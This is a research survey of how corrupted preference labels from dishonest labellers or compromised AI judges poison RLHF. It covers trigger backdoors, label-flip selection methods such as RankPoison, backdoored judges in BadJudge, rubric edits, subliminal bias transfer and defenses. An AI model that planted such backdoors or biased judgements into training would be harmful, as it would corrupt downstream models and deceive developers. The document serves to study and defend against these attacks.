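The labels that matter most are on pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calls these mixed pairs. If answers are paired at random, half the pairs are mixed when half of all answers have the trait, and about 2% are mixed when 1% of answers have it. A target model on a leaderboard of 100 models also appears in about 2% of random pairs.

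A rare trait gives the judge few chances to promote it, but honest judges also label few pairs in which only one answer has the trait. If 1% of answers have the trait in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, there are about 1,980 such pairs. A judge could control a tenth of these with 198 labels, or 0.2% of the dataset. Someone who wants to change how a model describes one company could likewise concentrate on prompts about that company. Promoting a new model on a leaderboard also takes few votes, because the model has few honest votes.

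A second judge rarely checks a preference label. The dataset MultiPref has four labels for each pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) used one chosen at random to imitate typical data collection. One source dataset for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had a single labeller for most comparisons. In another, PRISM, no two people rated the same item, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). Honest labels on similar answers can still dilute a false one, but with only one label for a pair, the developer can't see that another judge would have disagreed.

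*Whose Gold?* also shows that a stable ranking can hide disagreement about individual answers. Two pools of annotators chose opposite winners for 29.8% of the items but ranked the models in the same order. Many reversals can cancel out when a model's results are averaged, but a reward model learns from the individual labels.

The favoured trait may not be visible in the answers, in which case a developer could not find the bias by reading the pairs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers and an AI judge with a favourite animal chose between them. Training the first model on those choices shifted its own preference towards that animal, though unevenly across animals. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reported small shifts of this kind when a judge scored a model's answers during training,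 but detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

### A judge with a tenth of the labels

Suppose honest judges are indifferent to a trait. On mixed pairs, they choose the answer with the trait half the time. A compromised judge labels 10% of the pairs and always chooses the trait. Its win rate is then

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

The reward model fits a 55% win rate for the trait by giving it a reward of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This is equivalent to a lead of about 35 points on an Elo leaderboard.

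A careless judge who chose at random would have left the win rate at 50%. Independent errors in both directions average out as the dataset grows, but a consistent bias in one direction remains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, where they propose, without testing it, that stressful working conditions could bias labellers.

A reward of 0.20 seems small, but its effect depends on how strongly the next stage of training pursues reward. Developers usually train the model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the version from before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard solution:

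policy ∝ reference × exp(r/β)

The policy is the trained model's probability of giving each answer, and the reference is the earlier model's. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.20 for the trait multiplies its odds by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If 10% of the reference model's answers had the trait, 45% of the trained model's will.

| Share of labels from the compromised judge | Trait's win rate | Fitted reward | Odds of the trait multiplied by | Answers with the trait, starting from 10% |
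| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 87% |

Optimizing less strongly for reward limits the damage. With β = 0.5, the judge who controls 10% of the labels multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The formula also amplifies honest preferences. If judges prefer one answer to another 75% of the time, β = 0.1 multiplies the preferred answer's relative odds by about 59,000. The trait's bonus is therefore far too small to make a clearly worse answer the likelier choice, but it can decide between answers of similar quality.

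A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. If 10% of answers have the trait and all are otherwise equal, the best of eight will have it 57% of the time. With the answers otherwise equal, the size of the trait's reward doesn't matter, so a judge supplying 1% of the labels would have the same effect as one supplying 10%.

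### What the example assumes

The factor of 7.4 depends on several assumptions:

- Honest judges are exactly indifferent. If they chose the trait less than 44% of the time, a judge with a tenth of the labels could not raise its win rate above half.
- Each pair has one label, and the compromised judge handles a random tenth of the mixed pairs.
- The reward model matches the win rates exactly. With a limited number of mixed pairs, n, the typical error in the trait's reward is about 2/√n. For 400 pairs that is 0.10, half the size of the bias.
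- Answers with the trait are otherwise as good as the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that the trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than answers without it. A few extremely high-scoring answers can therefore decide the outcome.
- Training reaches the formula's optimum, and the developer doesn't rescale the rewards. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, and would raise the factor from 7.4 to 55.

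Real training only approximates the optimum, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of these prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to those that corrected the user. When they kept the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

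### Three judges for each pair

A developer could have three judges label each pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose one judge is compromised and always favours the trait, while the other two judge honestly and independently. The trait then loses only when both honest judges reject it. If each honest judge picks the trait with probability h, its win rate is 1 − (1 − h)². If each pair instead went to one of the three judges at random, the win rate would be (1 + 2h)/3.

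| Each honest judge picks the trait | Three honest judges, majority | One of three compromised, majority | One of three compromised, one judge at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 40% | 35% | 64% | 60% |
| 30% | 22% | 51% | 53% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% | 47% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% | 40% |

The panel protects clear cases better than close ones. On evenly balanced pairs, the two honest judges disagree half the time, and the compromised judge then has the deciding vote. When each honest judge picks the trait only 10% of the time, they usually both reject it and outvote the compromised judge. Taking the majority vote does more harm than using one judge chosen at random from the panel whenever honest judges would pick the trait more than a third of the time.

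Such close cases are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in about 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

The same thing happens with a larger pool of judges. In the 10% example, suppose the developer has ten judges, one of them compromised, and draws three at random for each pair. The compromised judge is on 30% of the panels, so the trait's win rate on balanced pairs rises from 55% to 57.5%. With β = 0.1, the trait's odds increase about 20-fold instead of 7.4-fold.

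Keeping only unanimous labels would be worse. If one of three judges always favours the trait, the panel can never unanimously reject it, so the trait wins every mixed pair that the developer keeps. The filter would keep 25% of balanced pairs. Training on all three labels separately would lower the trait's win rate on balanced pairs to 67%.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

AI judges often share errors, so a large panel can contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with

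effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel was no more than 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on any of the three main datasets. Better ways of combining the votes made up at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

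Stronger judges don't necessarily solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known answers. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

A compromised judge has less influence when the honest judges agree more often. If the choices of the two honest judges have a correlation of 0.56, they split less often than independent judges would, so the compromised judge decides fewer pairs. The trait's win rate falls from 75% to 61% on pairs where each honest judge picks it half the time, and from 19% to 14% where each picks it 10% of the time. But honest judges who agree more also correct fewer of each other's ordinary mistakes.

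A panel offers less protection when an honest judge shares the compromised judge's bias. Suppose one honest judge also favours the trait on a random 20% of pairs, perhaps because both judges derive from the same model. If honest judges otherwise pick the trait 10% of the time, the panel picks it 35% of the time, compared with 19% without the shared bias. If the two judges share the bias on half the pairs, the panel picks the trait about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the 55% for a judge chosen at random.

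Judges can fail together even when their average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the correct labels on pairs where the judges most sensitive to answer order already supported the other answer. As they reversed up to 20% of the labels, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges seemed equivalent to 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, even though the panel's decisions had become less reliable. Prioritizing pairs with more support from outside the vulnerable group raised the accuracy of the retained labels from 79.1% to 81.4%, but the developer has to know which judges to distrust.

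### Fitting each judge separately

A developer can estimate each judge's preferences separately and then combine the estimates, instead of combining votes on each pair. Averaging the estimates would be risky because a judge who always picks responses with the trait has no finite estimate for its reward. Even if estimates are capped at 5, one such judge among ten would raise the average to 0.5, more than double the 0.20 from pooling all the labels.

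*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much safer method, based on the median of the judges' estimates for each feature. If nine judges are indifferent to the trait and one always favours it, the median reward stays near zero. It also stays near zero with two indifferent judges and one compromised judge, whereas a majority vote on each pair would give the trait a reward of ln 3, or 1.10.

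The median protects less when honest judges disagree. If one honest judge gives the trait a reward of 1 and the other gives it −1, a compromised judge who gives it 1 or more makes the median 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any method that removes every incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit to the labellers. Their own method removes the incentive only approximately, and its guarantees assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

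The developer must also know who wrote each label and have enough labels from each judge to estimate that judge's preferences. According to *Whose Gold?*, few datasets with several labels per pair keep the individual judges' labels. The widely used HelpSteer2 dataset provides only combined scores, without annotator identities.

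## What happened when preference labels were corrupted on purpose?

In most experiments on corrupted preference labels, researchers reversed some of the labels in an existing dataset or added new pairs, then trained models on the result. These experiments show what false labels do once they are in the data, but not how easily a real labeller could put them there. A few studies since 2025 have instead used AI judges that were biased or sabotaged.

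### Early experiments on altered datasets

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a labeller who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They used a public dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They picked prompts at random, added a trigger word to each and reversed the labels, so that the reward model would learn to prefer harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared.

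*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) altered the data only by reversing preference labels, which makes it the early experiment closest to what a dishonest labeller would do. The aim was to make the final model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length. Its selection method, RankPoison, picks pairs in which the longer answer lost, the two answers are about equally safe, and the difference in length is large. A single labeller could not normally select pairs this way, because it requires access to the whole dataset.

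In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs. They had an AI model rewrite good answers to praise or criticise a target, such as a company, and labelled most of the rewritten answers as preferred. They also added some of these answers to the examples that the final model learned to imitate before its reward training, so the labels were not the only cause of the results.

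Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 22 models trained directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. In one test they rewrote preferred answers to mention a target such as Tesla, and in the other they reversed labels to make the models' answers less helpful or less honest. Both tests used a trigger.

| Aim | Pairs changed | Reward model | Final model | Side effects |
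| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 4% | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 30% | No clear backdoor | None found without the trigger |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 5% | Accuracy fell to 28% | Harmful answers after the trigger | None found without the trigger |
| Longer answers | 5% | Preferred the longer answer in 50% of test pairs, up from 42% | Longer answers than the unaltered model's on 73% of prompts | Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% |
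| Praise or criticism of a target | 1% or 4.6% | Preferred planted answers to the original winners about 90% of the time, up from 65% or 22% | Attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases | Reward model equally accurate on ordinary pairs |
| Mentions of a target after a trigger | 3% | None used | Mentions rose by between 1 and 82 percentage points | Less helpful answers in two of three models checked |
| Less helpful answers after a trigger | 5% | None used | Helpfulness score fell by 21 to 58 points | Under 1 point of change without the trigger |

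An attack can work so well that any user would notice it. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried 12 times to plant praise, and in ten of those attempts the final model praised its target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the prompt was unrelated to the target. Planting criticism was harder, and in five cases the final model did what the attacker wanted in 3% of answers or fewer.

The models that Fu and colleagues tested varied greatly in how vulnerable they were to the attack, and larger ones were not consistently safer. The design of the attack mattered just as much. With 3% of pairs changed, Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 percentage points with the standard trigger and by up to 97 points with other triggers, so a low figure in this study is weak evidence that a model is safe.

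Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of altered pairs. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, their fit gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no altered pairs, 0.25% with 1%, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%. This suggests that very small attacks do little and that the damage then increases quite suddenly, although Fu and colleagues concluded that even a minimal amount of false data can change a model substantially.

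### Does the damage reach the final model?

A reward model is much easier to corrupt than the model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr reversed just 212 labels, 0.5% of their dataset, and the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%, meaning it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Yet the backdoor appeared in the final model only when they reversed about 5% of the labels. The reward models at 4% and 5% were almost equally corrupted, so no one could have predicted from the reward model's accuracy alone which attack would work.

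One likely reason is that the final model was rarely trained on the trigger. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts in both stages of training, so with 0.5% of labels reversed, only one prompt in 200 rewarded the final model for harmful behaviour. With 3% reversed, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts but worked after two. It was weaker than a single pass at 5%, even though the model had seen more triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of false labels probably matters more than the number of triggered prompts the model sees.

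A bias without a trigger avoids this obstacle because the final model can express it in response to any prompt. But reward training can only strengthen something the model already writes now and then. Baumgärtner and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the final model on those winners. They repeated this three times. The attack succeeded whenever the model already mentioned the target in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that rate, about four in five prompts will have at least one such answer among the 32. At a rate of 0.1%, only 3% of prompts would have one, so the reward model could seldom reinforce the bias.

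The reward model's bias also had to be strong. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model scored the planted answers above the original winners at least 82.8% of the time.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains why there is no general formula for how much damage reaches the final model. Reversing one label changes the reward model's gradient by a known amount, but the effect on the final model depends on the training algorithm, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the kinds of behaviour the model can learn.

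Corrupted labels can also make the final model more harmful without changing the reward model's accuracy, so testing only the reward model can miss the damage. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on randomly chosen pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the reward model still picked the safer answer 69.9% of the time, the same as before. But the final model's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%.

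Training directly on the labels removes the intermediate stage, which could make an attack easier. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that making 0.5% of the data false could cause harmful behaviour in models trained this way, a tenth of the share Rando and Tramèr needed. The two figures come from different attacks, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

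More recent evidence shows that corrupted labels can lose much of their effect even when a model is trained on them directly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) altered 10% of the training pairs to teach two models to express a negative view of AI whenever the topic came up. Both models learned to favour the negative answer on nearly all of the altered pairs, but on new prompts the attack worked only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. It is evidently easier for a model to learn to prefer an answer it is given than to write a similar one.

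### Chosen and random reversals

Rando and Tramèr tested whether an attacker who can choose which labels to reverse needs to reverse fewer of them. They reversed labels on the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, as measured by an uncorrupted reward model. The table shows the corrupted reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Labels reversed | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest difference |
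| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

Choosing which pairs to alter clearly helped at 3%, made no real difference at 4% or 5%, and hurt at 0.5%. This is probably because every altered pair contains the trigger, so all the false labels already have the same effect on training, and there is little to gain from picking the best examples.

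Choosing which pairs to reverse helped Wang and colleagues much more. With 5% of labels reversed, the final model's answers were longer than the unaltered model's on 73% of prompts when they chose the pairs with RankPoison, and on 57% when they chose them at random. The average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or parts of words) to 86 with chosen pairs and 74 with random ones. The model also gave fewer harmful answers with chosen pairs (9.9%) than with random ones (13.7%).

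The reward model's results suggest why. Each reversed label turned a win for the shorter answer into a win for the longer one, so reversing 5% of labels raised the longer answers' win rate in the data by 5 percentage points. The reward model's preference for longer answers rose by about as much, 4.5 points, when the labels were selected at random, but by 8.7 points when RankPoison selected them. Pairs with a large gap in length are clearer examples of the preference. When only 1% of labels were reversed, however, RankPoison did no better than random selection.

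"Random" has a narrow meaning in both studies. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to every pair they altered, and Wang and colleagues drew only from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, so the reversals in each study all pushed in one direction. The results provide little evidence about careless labellers, whose mistakes partly cancel out.

### Judges that really were compromised

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AI judges with a backdoor. They trained a judge to grade answers from 1 to 5 and corrupted 10% of its training data so that it would give top marks to any answer containing a trigger. They trained a second model to put the trigger in all its answers. When the attacker could choose which training records to change, the second model's average grade rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Even with 1% of the data corrupted, it rose from 1.4 to 4.6.

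The attack was less reliable when the attacker had only the access of a dishonest labeller. Tong and colleagues let this attacker change the text and grade of some records, but not choose which records. The average grade rose from 1.4 to 3.0 when the trigger was a rare word, from 2.4 to 4.6 when it was a writing style, and only from 1.4 to 1.7 when it was a type of sentence structure.

This limited access did not help the attacker against judges that compare two answers, the kind that produces preference labels. The attacker's model won 27.5% of comparisons before the attack and 25% after it. An attacker who could choose the records raised the win rate from 22.5% to 95%, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o mini on ordinary answers fell from 79% to 54%. A developer who compared the judge with another model would probably notice this drop, though Tong and colleagues call it slight.

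*BadJudge* shows that someone can sabotage a judge. It did not train a model on the corrupted judge's decisions, so it does not show how much of the sabotage a reward model or a final model would inherit.

A judge can also be compromised through its rubric, the written instructions for grading. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested small, natural-looking edits that kept the original criteria and required no access to the judge's internal workings. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the most effective edits cut the judge's accuracy on a chosen subject by up to 27.9% while its results on a standard benchmark held up. Models trained on the judge's labels learned the bias, and correcting the rubric afterwards did not repair them. This is the clearest warning among the experiments with a truly compromised judge, because the usual test missed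 errors that reached the trained model.

Ordinary users and training platforms can corrupt preference labels too, not only labellers and people who control a judge. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies users who try to plant false information by voting answers up or down in an ordinary chat service, much as a dishonest voter would in an arena. They can't insert text into the training data directly, so the model first has to write the false claim. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that reverses labels on a chosen topic, so honest labelling would not protect the model.

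### Hidden preferences

The judges that passed on a preference for an animal through lists of numbers were also truly biased, but the effect was strong only under favourable conditions. Magistrali and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as both judge and student. The student wrote five lists for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much each list's probability rose when they told the judge that it loved the animal, and used the lists with the largest and smallest increases as a preference pair.

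To check that the labels caused the change, they trained a second student on the same pairs with every label reversed. With direct preference training, the first student favoured the animal more than the second did on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions. The figure for pandas was 52%, about chance.

Most AI judges state their choice in words, and a judge that did so was much worse at passing on the preference. When Magistrali and colleagues told the judge to love the animal and asked which list it preferred, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. If anything, the labels pushed the student in the wrong direction. Judges trained to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. The strong results therefore depend on isolating the bias by measuring the judge's internal probabilities, which an ordinary labelling system would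 not do.

Kim and Choi used a more realistic method, training with numerical scores instead of preference labels. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, and found a reliable shift towards the judge's favourite in 17. When they removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites, the shift disappeared in both combinations where they tested this.

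The shifts were small. In the 17 successful combinations, the relative probability of naming one animal over the other differed by 2% to 18% between students whose judges preferred opposite animals. When Kim and Choi had students write out their answers, they saw a change in only two of 12 combinations, and the evidence for those was weak. Judges with 8 billion parameters had no detectable effect on the much smaller students, even when judge and student came from the same model family.

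They then replaced the judge's animal preference with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed a reliable shift, but two of those shifted away from what the judge liked. The students' implied choices moved by about one percentage point at most. A hidden preference can evidently spread this way, but an attacker would have little control over which direction the students shift.

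### Which remedies worked?

Testing the reward models on ordinary pairs did not reveal the attacks. In experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Baumgärtner and colleagues, accuracy on those pairs hardly changed, because the models had learned the attacker's preference in addition to the honest ones.

Deleting suspicious labels worked only partly. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of labels that disagreed most with the reward model's predictions. This cut the share of prompts with longer answers from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12%. RankPoison selects pairs whose answers are about equally safe, so the reversed labels don't disagree strongly with the predictions. The filter probably removes many uncorrupted labels on clear cases of harm instead.

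Noise-tolerant losses, which are training formulas designed to cope with wrong labels, also helped little. Fu and colleagues tested one, rDPO, on an attack that made answers less helpful or less harmless. The average damage was 28.6 points, slightly less than the 30.0 for standard direct training, although the paper describes rDPO as more vulnerable. Such methods typically assume that errors occur at random throughout the data. Here the attacker had reversed the labels on prompts with the trigger, so those prompts had no honest labels to outweigh the false ones.

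Another training formula, IPO, which is meant to reduce overfitting, lowered the average damage to 22.7 points. But it changed the model's helpfulness by 21 points when the trigger was absent, compared with 12 for standard training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) designs the training to withstand a limited number of label reversals, including those made by an attacker.

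Using separate sources of data looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues used an uncorrupted reward model to rank answers from their corrupted final model. It rarely ranked an answer with a planted message first unless most of the answers contained one. They did not retrain the final model with it, so the result shows only that the uncorrupted reward model would usually have rewarded other answers. This approach also requires at least one source of labels that the attacker can't reach.

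The best remedy for the backdoored judges in *BadJudge* was to average the parameters of two judges, one trained to grade single answers and one to compare pairs. Although both contained the backdoor, averaging them cut the rate of top marks for the attacker's model from 94% to zero. It also raised agreement with GPT-4o mini on ordinary answers from 45% to 54%. More training on clean data reduced the rate of top marks to 6%, while adding worked examples to the judge's instructions reduced it only to 75%. These results are for the simplest trigger, a rare word, and this test does not show whether averaging would remove a broad bias, for example towards one company.

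Agreement between judges helps only if enough of them are honest and independent. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies how to combine scores from a panel whose members may be corrupted, shows that no method can reliably recover the right score once corrupted judges are the majority, unless the developer knows more about how they behave. It also reports that correlations between AI judges are typically 0.3 to 0.7. Kohli likewise found that a unanimous verdict from an AI panel is much weaker evidence than it appears.

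Nobody seems to have tested human spot-checks against deliberately reversed labels. Checking randomly chosen labels would probably be inefficient, based on a rough calculation. Suppose a checker disagrees with 30% of honest labels, because many pairs are close, and with 70% of reversed ones. If an attacker reverses 5% of the labels, the disagreement rate rises only from 30% to 32%. The checker would need to examine about 2,100 labels for that rise to exceed two standard errors.

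Checking each labeller individually would work much better. If one labeller supplied all the false labels by reversing every judgement, checking 20 labels per person would turn up about 14 disagreements for that labeller and about six for each of the others. A labeller who gave false labels on only one topic would be harder to catch.

A developer can also test an AI judge before training begins. Kim and Choi propose telling the judge to favour a named trait, then its opposite, and measuring how its scores for the student's existing answers change. They also measure whether the answers it favours would push the student towards the trait. In their 12 tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest predicted push showed no effect, and the other nine started to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed, so the test is better at ruling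 out a problem than at predicting the final result. It also covers only traits the developer thinks to name.
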